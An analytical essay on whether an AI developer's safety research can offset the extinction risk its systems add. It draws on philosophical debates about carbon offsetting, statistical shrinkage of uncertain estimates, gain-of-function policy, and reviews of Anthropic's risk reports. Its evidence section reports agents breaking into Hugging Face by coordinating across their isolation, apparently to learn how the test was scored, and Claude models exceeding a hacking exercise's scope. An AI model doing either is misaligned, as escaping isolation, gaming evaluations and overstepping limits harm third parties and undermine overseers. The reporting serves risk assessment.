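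## Whether safety work can offset the risk a developer imposes

A firm that cannot excuse its work by pointing to its rivals may still point to the good it does. Firm F could admit that its systems add 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, but reply that its safety research lowers the risk by at least as much. *Offsetting* means pairing an act that raises risk with one that lowers it, so that together they leave risk no higher.

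Offsetting is most familiar from air travel. An average American emits more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) puts the price of offsetting this at $210 a year. The paper rejects the view that someone who pays is in the same moral position as someone who never emitted anything. Philosophers have debated that view mostly in relation to climate, but the conditions they propose can also be applied to a developer's safety work.

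### When two acts together add no risk

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, the philosophers Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a risky act becomes permissible because another act reduces the risk by the same amount. In one of their cases, a man takes his motor boat out on a river and releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. While he is out, he runs a machine that removes 100 units of the toxin from the water. Barry and Cullity think he acts permissibly as far as risk is concerned, because the townspeople are in no more danger than if he had stayed at home.

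Now suppose that the townspeople had paid him to remove the 100 units, and he then went boating and put 100 units back. The sum is the same, but he already owed them the clean-up, so the clean-up cannot excuse the trip. Or suppose he runs no machine, but pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then takes his own boat out. Barry and Cullity think this is wrong too, although the river ends up no dirtier than if Ned had gone.

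To explain these judgements, they compare each pair of acts with several baselines, which Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, sets out as follows:

- The *standard baseline* is the danger people would face if the actor did neither act.
- The *moralised baseline* is the danger they would face if the actor did only what he already had a duty to do. (It is narrower than a baseline on which everybody does as they should.)
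- The *attributional baseline* is the danger they would face if the actor did neither act and the other person's risky act, which he prevented, did not happen either.

A pair of acts passes only if the risk it imposes is not excessive compared with any of these baselines or with another baseline that combines them. In the table's example, the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin.

| What the man does | Toxin afterwards | Standard baseline | Moralised baseline | Attributional baseline |
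|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats and runs the machine | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Boats after the town pays him to run it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Boats after paying Ned to stay at home | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Only the top row passes. In each of the others, the river holds 100 units more than one of the baselines allows.

### Removing a danger and preventing someone else's

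Barry and Cullity call it *sequestering* when people remove as much of a dangerous substance as they released, for example by planting trees that absorb carbon. They call it *forestalling* when people stop others from releasing it, for example by giving families cleaner cooking stoves. Forestalling gets no credit under the attributional baseline, so on their view an air passenger can offset a flight with trees but generally not with stoves.

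Berkey agrees that something is wrong with buying Ned off. He thinks the man is using Ned's bad intentions as an excuse for a trip that benefits only himself. If no machine could remove the toxin, nobody would be entitled to go boating, whatever Ned planned.

But he thinks the attributional baseline goes too far when a machine is available. Suppose removing 100 units costs $100 and Ned will stay at home for $50. The man could spend $100 on the machine, in which case both men go boating and the river ends up with 1,100 units. Or he could pay Ned $50 and spend the other $50 on removing 50 units, which leaves 1,050. The townspeople would much prefer the second option, but it fails because it is 50 units above the attributional baseline, while the dirtier option passes. A rule against endangering people is hard to defend if it forbids the option that is safest for them.

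Berkey instead proposes that people who impose a risk must spend at least what it would cost to remove all of it themselves, and must use whatever mix of methods lowers the danger most. The rule is demanding in practice. Carbon offsets are cheap largely because few people buy them, so Berkey concludes that a conscientious traveller should pay what they would cost if everyone bought them.

Hill argues in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting* that even sequestering fails. He imagines someone who fires into a crowd to see how a gun works. The gun has a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired, and the gunman leaves it on long enough to save one person for each person he kills. The expected number of deaths does not rise, he stops nobody else from shooting, and nobody has paid him to use the switch. Hill argues that if the boater passes every baseline, so does the gunman.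 Someone defending the boater could answer that anyone who can stop bullets without sacrificing anything already has a duty to do so. But then the boater also has a duty to run his machine, so he too fails the moralised baseline. Hill concludes that both should have provided the protection without creating the danger.

### Whether the people harmed are the people helped

Donating to one person does not make up for injuring another. Stefánsson argues in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* that carbon offsets have the same problem. Weather is so sensitive to small changes that emitting carbon in one place and removing it elsewhere will cause some storms and prevent others. The people hit by the new storms do not benefit when others are spared, and the emitter owed each of them a duty not to harm them.

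Stefánsson therefore thinks that people who have emitted carbon should spend the money on whatever does the most good. By his figures, $6,000 would offset an average American's lifetime emissions and save between half a year and seven years of life in total. The same sum given to a malaria charity would save one or two lives, usually those of young children.

Barry and Cullity reply in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* that an action can change who gets hurt without making anyone more likely to get hurt. Suppose a draw from a bag will decide which of a hundred people suffers a harm, and someone shakes the bag first. The shake will almost certainly change the victim, but everybody's chance is still 1 in 100. They say that emitting carbon and removing enough of it at the right times is like shaking the bag. By contrast, a boater who pollutes one river and cleans another makes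 one town less safe and a different town safer. Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, also holds that shifting climate harms from some people to others need not be unjust, since nobody can avoid doing it.

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, test this reply with a harsher case. A mercenary fires several rounds into the air so that they fall on a crowd of civilians, then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She cannot predict who will pick it up, and it lowers each person's risk of death by as much as her bullets raised it. She has still clearly acted wrongly.

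Her act is wrong partly because, unlike a boater, she meant to kill people. But Hill's gunman is merely reckless, and few people would excuse him either. Restoring everyone's odds may remove one complaint against a risky act without making the act permissible, and Barry and Cullity claim no more than that.

### Where offsetting would have to stop

John and colleagues also describe an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety improvements that save at least as many lives elsewhere. Almost nobody thinks the payment makes the arson permissible. John and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts carbon offsets will have trouble explaining why it doesn't.

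If a donation can make some wrong act permissible, it seems that a larger donation could do the same for a very slightly worse act. Repeating this step many times leads from offsetting a holiday flight to offsetting arson and eventually mass murder. To avoid this result, a defender of offsetting has to say that a donation can make one wrong act permissible but that no donation, however large, can do so for another act almost exactly as bad. Otherwise, the defender has to deny either that wrongs form a smooth scale or that "at least as seriously wrong as" carries over from one comparison to the next, and John and colleagues find both denials implausible. They conclude that helping other people never makes a harmful act permissible. Preventing the harm itself can make the act permissible, as when a factory puts a filter on its own chimney.

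The same slippery slope argument applies to a developer. If safety research can offset a 2% risk of extinction, it should be able to offset 2.01%, and by small steps 50%. Letting the required offset grow faster than the risk could soften the dilemma. Suppose a developer that adds a risk of *x* must remove *x* / (1 − 10*x*) elsewhere. It would have to remove 2.5 points of risk for an added risk of 2%, 10 points for 5% and 90 points for 9%, and at 10% no amount would be enough. Crossing the 10% limit would change little, because the offset required just below it is already too large to achieve, but anyone proposing the rule would still have to justify setting the limit there.

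### Applying the conditions to a developer

Barry and Cullity's cases are about rivers and the atmosphere. Applying them to AI relies on an analogy that fits some kinds of safety work better than others.

If F trains its model to refuse to help build weapons, it directly lowers the risk its own product adds, like the filter on the chimney. Accounting for this work therefore requires no theory of offsetting. F's 2 points are the added risk that remains after such work.

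Helping rivals is more like handing out cooking stoves. If F publishes a safety technique, other firms still release their models, but each model is less dangerous. In the earlier example, where the total risk is 8%, F adds 2 points itself but keeps its rivals' share 2.5 points lower than it would otherwise be. The standard baseline is therefore 8.5%, and F lowers the risk by half a point. The attributional baseline subtracts F's own 2 points without adding back the 2.5 points it prevents, so it is 6%, and F raises the risk by 2 points. When all the danger a firm prevents would have come from other firms, the attributional baseline gives the same result as the added-risk test.

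The distinction between sequestering and forestalling also gives awkward results for AI. Suppose F has a technique that would remove 2 points of risk from a rival's model, either as a safeguard installed the day before release or as a defence deployed the day after. Everyone would be about equally safe either way, but F would get credit only for the defence, because only the defence removes a danger that already exists.

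Berkey's rule avoids this problem but creates another for F. It requires F to spend what it would cost to remove its own 2 points of risk, but F can't buy a way to remove extinction risk. If no method exists at any price, Berkey's reasoning about the river suggests that nobody may impose the risk for their own benefit, whatever their rivals intend. F's best answer relies on an exception Berkey allows, that a bystander may injure an attacker to save the victim because the victim's interests justify it. For the exception to apply, F would have to be building AI for the sake of the people it endangers, not for profit.

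Stefánsson's objection about who is harmed and who is helped mostly disappears when the risk is extinction rather than carbon, because F's model endangers everyone alive and research that prevents extinction protects everyone alive. The objection returns if the protection comes late. Suppose F adds a 2% risk today and its research will remove 2.5 percentage points of risk in 30 years. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, only about 47% of the people now alive would live to benefit, so the average person alive today bears 2 points of risk for about 1.2 points of protection.

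Delay also matters more in offsetting AI risk than in offsetting carbon. Barry and Cullity calculate that if offsets take effect a year after the emissions, an emitter's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about four hours in total, compared with six months if the emitter buys no offsets. The loss is so small because the emissions go without an offset for only one year, while the gas would otherwise stay in the air for more than a thousand. An AI system, however, could cause extinction in its first year. If F's systems carry a 0.5% risk of extinction each year and the research that would cancel it takes four years, humanity runs a risk of about 2% in the meantime, and no later discovery can make up for an extinction.

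The benefit also has to reduce the same kind of risk that the developer imposes. Cheap software for charities may do a lot of good, but it does not lower anyone's chance of dying in an extinction event.

F should count only work that would not have happened anyway and that it did not already owe. Suppose its research removes 2.5 points of risk, but the same scientists would have achieved half of that at a university. That leaves 1.25 points. If 0.5 of those come from tests the law requires, F can claim 0.75 points against the 2 it adds, and the two acts together raise risk by 1.25 points. F also gets no credit for safety work it has promised the public, just as the boater gets none for a clean-up the town has paid for.

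Finally, the boater can measure how much toxin his machine removes, whereas F has to estimate what its research achieves. This raises the further question of whether such an estimate should count for as much as a danger supported by better evidence.

### What Anthropic claims for its own work

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rates the current risks as low and lists the good it can do as a leading AI company. It adds that these benefits may have to count for more if the risks rise. Anthropic tries to count only its own contribution, beyond what the industry does as a whole, and does not say that its safety work cancels a specific amount of risk.

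Some benefits of Anthropic's work have little to do with extinction, such as discounts of 70–75% for non-profit organisations and tools for biologists. Others are safety practices that competitors can copy. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, and Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. It has also published some of its methods for preventing theft and misuse. It supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and informs governments and the public, partly by publishing experiments on how its own models could go wrong, including cases in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

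Most of the benefits that affect the risk of extinction come from changing what other developers do, either by example or through regulation. Barry and Cullity would count this as forestalling, which on their view could not excuse a risk from Anthropic's own systems, although it could on the standard baseline.

Anthropic also has to answer Hill's complaint that people should provide the protection without creating the danger. The company argues that it cannot provide this protection without building the models. It says that a competitive business is the best place to find ways to make safeguards cheap enough for such a business, and that building widely used models gives it credibility with policymakers. John and colleagues allow for cases like this, in which someone gets the means to do good only by doing the harmful thing. Their example is a business flight that earns the traveller a great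 deal of money. They think such cases are uncommon and doubt that these cases count as offsetting. They would call them choosing the lesser evil, which requires the person to show that no better option was available.

A central question is therefore how much safety work requires a frontier company. The same report estimates that dozens of outside researchers are studying Anthropic's released models for signs of dangerous behaviour at any time. So people can do valuable work without building frontier models, although someone has to build the models they study. Work on a company's internal safeguards is harder to do from outside. Anthropic says that it should not try to keep its position no matter what, but that the position would be hard to regain.

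### How employees weigh their own part

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that its benefits do not currently justify the danger. He supports restraints to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely, and says Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race on its own.

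Carlsmith could hold all these views and still believe that he makes the outcome a little better by joining, much as Glover's scientist might do more good by taking the weapons job. He is not claiming that safety work has offset the risk.

One reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares in the company, since he might have to give advice that would lower their value. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but planned to take the shares for now, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly for personal reasons such as security and family. He would keep the decision under review. According to another employee, Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations of shares to charity three to one, on up to half of their holdings. Such donations could pay for a lot of safety research. They also resemble the business traveller's earnings, because the money depends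 on the success of the company whose risks it would help to offset.

Another Anthropic employee, who works on making its models more capable, has written that he believes this work lowers existential risk on balance, but that there is about a 25% chance that it is a terrible mistake. Whether the work lowers risk on average depends on the size of each effect. If there is a 75% chance that it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it lowers the risk on average only if the mistake would raise it by less than 1.5 points. If the mistake would raise it by 2 points, the average effect is an increase of about 0.1 points.

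Someone can make such a bet sincerely and still be reckless. Barry and Cullity hold that the relevant probabilities are those supported by the evidence a person ought to know about, whatever that person believes. An employee who had never looked hard at the case against his work could be negligent even if he was confident that he was helping.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Critics of safety research at AI companies object that much of it also speeds up AI development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly for safety, as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn language models into products, such as ChatGPT, that ordinary people wanted to use.

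A safety technique can also make AI systems more useful, which leads companies to build more of them, as if the boater on the river had invented a machine that removes toxin but also makes boating more attractive. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from each system by 20%, but companies build 30% more systems because they are more useful. If each system's share of the risk is small, the total risk is then 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04 times what it was. In general, a technique that removes a fraction *f* of the risk per system doesn't reduce the total risk if the number of systems grows by *f* / (1 − *f*) or more, which is 25% for a technique that cuts the risk by 20%.

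Developers can reply that competitors would refuse to adopt a technique that made models less useful, so it would protect hardly anyone. This is reasonable, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for trying to limit the burden its safeguards impose. But the usefulness that persuades rivals to copy a technique also gives them a reason to build more, so a developer that takes credit for the copying should subtract any risk the extra building adds. How much to subtract depends on whether faster development raises the risk, which Anthropic says is not obvious.

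The side-effect is much larger for some projects than for others. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, while testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon does little for sales. Better security against theft may even slow the race, since it keeps a company's discoveries from its rivals as well as from criminals.

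## Whether uncertain reductions should count as much as better-evidenced risks

A developer usually has better evidence for the danger it creates than for the danger it removes. Its engineers can test whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, but not whether it would save humanity from an engineered pandemic in 2050. For the model to do that, researchers would have to use it to design a vaccine, factories would have to make enough doses in time, and the pandemic would have to be one that humanity could not otherwise survive.

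Some people argue that the reductions in risk AI might bring should count for less than the risks it adds. According to this *asymmetry claim*, the added risks follow from abilities and incidents that people can observe, while the reductions depend on long chains of events. Opponents reply that both estimates are speculative, because nobody has observed an AI system causing extinction, and getting from a model that breaks into networks to one that kills everyone also takes a long chain of events.

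### Evidence that AI adds risk

Several incidents in 2026 support the asymmetry claim. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 700 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to work together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

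Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and internet access, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

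Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of roughly 481 million found no others as serious.

These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can exceed the limits people set for them and cooperate to do so. They are much weaker evidence for any particular probability of extinction. Nobody can derive a figure such as 2% from nine runs in 43, because killing everyone would take far greater abilities than these agents had, and nobody has measured how systems with such abilities would behave.

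Estimates of the added risk can also depend on a chain of uncertain steps. thezvi describes how Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, estimates the chance that a well-resourced group causes a catastrophe with a new biological weapon. It puts the chance that a given group makes an attempt at 1–10%, that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group.

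The totals thezvi quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. The highest total is 400 times the lowest, and thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low. These figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction, which Anthropic considers implausible from a pathogen alone.

The evidence can be weak even for models that already exist. Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for automated research in February rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the rating on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests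 of the model.

In October, in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic having made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

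Models' limited abilities will stop being reassuring as the models improve. The asymmetry claim is also weaker for future systems, which pose most of the extinction risk and which nobody has observed.

### Evidence that AI removes other risks

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argues that AI could help people manage such risks. Some tools would help people foresee problems and avoid catastrophic decisions. Others would help rivals cooperate, for example by automating negotiations between companies or countries. Forethought also proposes tools for particular dangers, including AI that does safety research. That AI would help only if people automated safety research early enough to keep up with research that makes AI more capable.

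These are proposals, but AI has already produced measurable results in computer security. In 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Safer software could make it harder for AI agents to break into other companies' computers, as they did at Hugging Face. But few proposed routes to human extinction begin with an ordinary software flaw, and attackers can use the same skills.

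In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dozens of toxins and other dangerous proteins. Companies that make DNA to order use software to spot dangerous requests, and it missed many of the redesigned versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The update made people safer than they would have been with the old software, but compared with a world without AI, it mostly offset a risk that AI had added.

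Nobody has shown that AI tools lower the risk of extinction by a particular amount. The evidence for both added and reduced risk mostly concerns the early steps towards a catastrophe or its prevention, and nobody can test the last steps. The evidence for added risk is still somewhat stronger, because AI agents have already attacked real organisations without permission, whereas no AI tool has yet stopped an attempt to cause a global catastrophe, as far as anyone knows.

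### Unlikely, unreliable and conditional benefits

People can doubt a claimed benefit for several reasons, which call for different corrections.

A defence with a well-established 10% chance of removing 5 percentage points of risk is unlikely to help, but it removes 0.5 points on average, so it is worth as much as a certain reduction of 0.5 points. Halving that figure because the defence will probably fail would count the same doubt twice, since the 10% already includes the chance of failure.

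An estimate may be *unreliable*. The analysts who gave the 10% figure might have no record of being right about such defences, so the true chance could be 1% or 30%. This is a reason to adjust the estimate, by an amount that depends on what else they know.

A benefit may also be *conditional* on AI being safe. In the opening example, the company's model adds a 2% risk of extinction and cuts the other dangers from 6% to 3%. The total of 4.9% already allows for the futures in which the model kills everyone and so protects nobody. But a model could also fail to protect people without killing them, for example by doing poor safety research that its developers trust. Suppose it has a 70% chance of working as planned, a 28% chance of making no difference and a 2% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is then

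0.02 + 0.70 × 0.03 + 0.28 × 0.06 ≈ 5.8%,

which is barely below 6%. If the chance of success fell below about 63%, the model would raise the total.

Evidence that models misbehave therefore affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose that after the Hugging Face break-in, the analysts raise their estimate of the added risk from 2% to 3% and lower their estimate of the chance of success from 70% to 60%. The estimated total risk rises from 5.8% to 7.0%, and the model no longer passes the net-change test. A narrow program for designing vaccines would be less affected, because its usefulness does not depend on whether a powerful general-purpose agent can be trusted.

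### Shrinking unreliable estimates

Statisticians often correct unreliable estimates by *shrinking* them towards a *prior*, which describes what they expected before they saw the estimate. Suppose they expect effects of a certain kind to average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two-thirds lie within a point of zero. If an estimate *y* has a standard error of *σ* points, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the corrected value is

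*y* / (1 + *σ*²).

Suppose a developer estimates that its safety work lowers extinction risk by 5 percentage points and that its systems raise it by 2. The estimate of the reduction is much less reliable than the estimate of the increase.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 5 points | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| Risk added | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point |
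| Net change | −3 points | | +0.5 points |

The developer seemed to lower the total risk by 3 points, but after the correction it seems to raise the risk by half a point. If the two errors are independent, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the developer lowers the risk.

After the correction, a reduction of half a point should count as much as half a point of added risk, at least for someone who wants to minimise total risk. The correction has already cut the estimated reduction from 5 points to 0.5 because the evidence is weak, so a further discount would count that weakness twice.

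One good reason to shrink estimates is that people tend to publicise the projects that look best, and those projects often look best only because of chance errors in their estimates. Suppose a developer has ten projects that achieve nothing and estimates each one's effect with a standard error of 3 points. On average, the best-looking project would appear to remove about 4.6 points of risk, so a claim of 5 points would be unsurprising.

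But the result depends heavily on the prior. The table repeats the calculation with different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Risk removed | Risk added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 points | 1.5 | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| 3 points | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| 5 points | 3.7 | 1.9 | −1.8 |

The developer passes the net-change test if the prior's standard deviation is above about 2.1 points. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the probability of a true reduction of at least 5 points is about 1 in 3.5 million before any evidence is considered. Someone who picks that prior because large benefits from AI seem far-fetched has assumed the answer to the question the test is meant to settle.

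The corrected figure also depends on the average reduction the analysts expect from safety work. If they expected 2 points rather than zero, the corrected reduction would be 2.3 points, and the developer would pass.

Shrinking an estimate toward a prior is legitimate when the prior comes from experience. A charity that had funded a hundred safety projects could compare what supporters predicted with what the projects achieved, and use the results to judge the next prediction. No such record exists for extinction risk, so an analyst should show the results for several priors. Using a narrow prior for benefits and a wide one for dangers would assume the conclusion, unless there were evidence that the two differ in this way.

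### Gain-of-function research

Governments have faced a similar problem with *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how it might become more dangerous. The research could help people prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier for mammals to catch through the air.

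Here the danger was as hard to estimate as the benefit. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each year a laboratory did such work with influenza. Ron Fouchier, who had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, replied that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic far less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, even though both sides could draw on records of laboratory accidents.

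The government commissioned a study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which published it in 2016. The firm estimated the risk of accidents with numbers, largely by comparing modified viruses with ones that laboratories already handled. But it described the benefits in words, asking what each kind of experiment could contribute to vaccines or disease surveillance and whether safer research could achieve the same thing.

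This avoided making the benefits seem more precisely known than they were, and AI developers should also answer the question about safer research. But the study could not produce a single figure for the net change in risk, so officials still had to decide how much the benefits were worth.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for the most dangerous proposals. Officials could fund a proposal only if its potential benefits justified its risks and no safer method would answer the same question as well. The government issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had replaced that policy.

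The 2017 rule is a useful precedent for AI because it allowed uncertain benefits to count but not to excuse a danger that researchers could avoid. It gives less guidance on how large the benefits must be, because reviewers decide what counts as "justified".

### Who should have to prove what

Some people would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to add a risk of catastrophe. A developer would then have to prove that its benefits outweigh the added risk before going ahead, and uncertain benefits would not count.

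Sunstein objects to strict precaution of this kind in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), because refusing to act also carries risks. A government that blocks an AI system might leave people exposed to a pandemic that the system would have stopped, and it cannot prove that it won't. If the government must prove that a choice is safe before making it, it may neither allow the system nor block it. Sunstein does support special attention to the worst case when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. But that does not favor either choice here, since extinction is the worst case for both.

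A better argument for making developers produce evidence first is that it can prevent a launch that would raise the risk. Suppose analysts think a launch is equally likely to lower the total risk by 3 points or raise it by 2. Launching now would lower the risk by 0.5 points on average. If a year of tests would show which estimate was right, people could launch only if doing so would lower the risk. Even if the background risk during that year added 0.1 points, testing first would lower the total by 1.4 points on average.

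Waiting would be worthwhile if the tests had more than a 10% chance of giving a clear answer. If they could not give one, the delay would add 0.1 points of risk with no benefit. The argument for waiting therefore depends on what the developer could learn in the meantime, and does not require treating uncertain benefits as zero.

A regulator also has practical reasons to place the burden of proof on the developer. Drug companies have to show that their medicines work, partly because they are well placed to run the trials and because they profit from approval. An AI company similarly has most of the evidence about its own models and gains from releasing them.

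### Assessors who profit from going ahead

In August, Anthropic again concluded that its AI development passes a cost-benefit test, and added the delayed release of its Mythos Preview model to its list of benefits. thezvi sees some merit in several of the claimed benefits but says the company obviously cannot be objective about the conclusion.

A biased assessment still carries some information, though perhaps not much. Suppose a company would announce a pass 95% of the time if it had passed such a test, and 80% of the time if it had not. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company had passed should raise that to only about 54% after the announcement. Shrinking the company's estimates would not fully correct the bias, because the standard formula assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

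Readers can learn more from facts that embarrass Anthropic, because it has little commercial reason to invent them. According to thezvi, for example, the August report discloses that about 50,000 people working for an outside contractor had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the filters against biological weapons.

The company's interpretation of such facts deserves more caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the best explanation for Claude's hacking incidents was a configuration error, not misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter. It has also filed with the American financial regulator to sell shares to the public, which gives more people a financial interest in a favourable interpretation.

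Outside assessors reduce this problem but do not solve it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But in November the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for a separate assessment, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good safety reason, but the removal keeps other experts from checking METR's conclusions.

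Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has still criticised Anthropic's evidence repeatedly, though nobody can tell whether a more distant assessor would have been harsher.

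Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR, suggests in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that it is easier to judge them and other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She adds that scientists outside the industry would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster development than company employees would.

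That would correct a bias towards speed, but it could introduce the opposite bias, since people who gain little from AI may be too quick to dismiss its benefits. Regulators could guard against both by asking the same outside team to estimate the risks a system adds and those it removes, and to publish its evidence for each.
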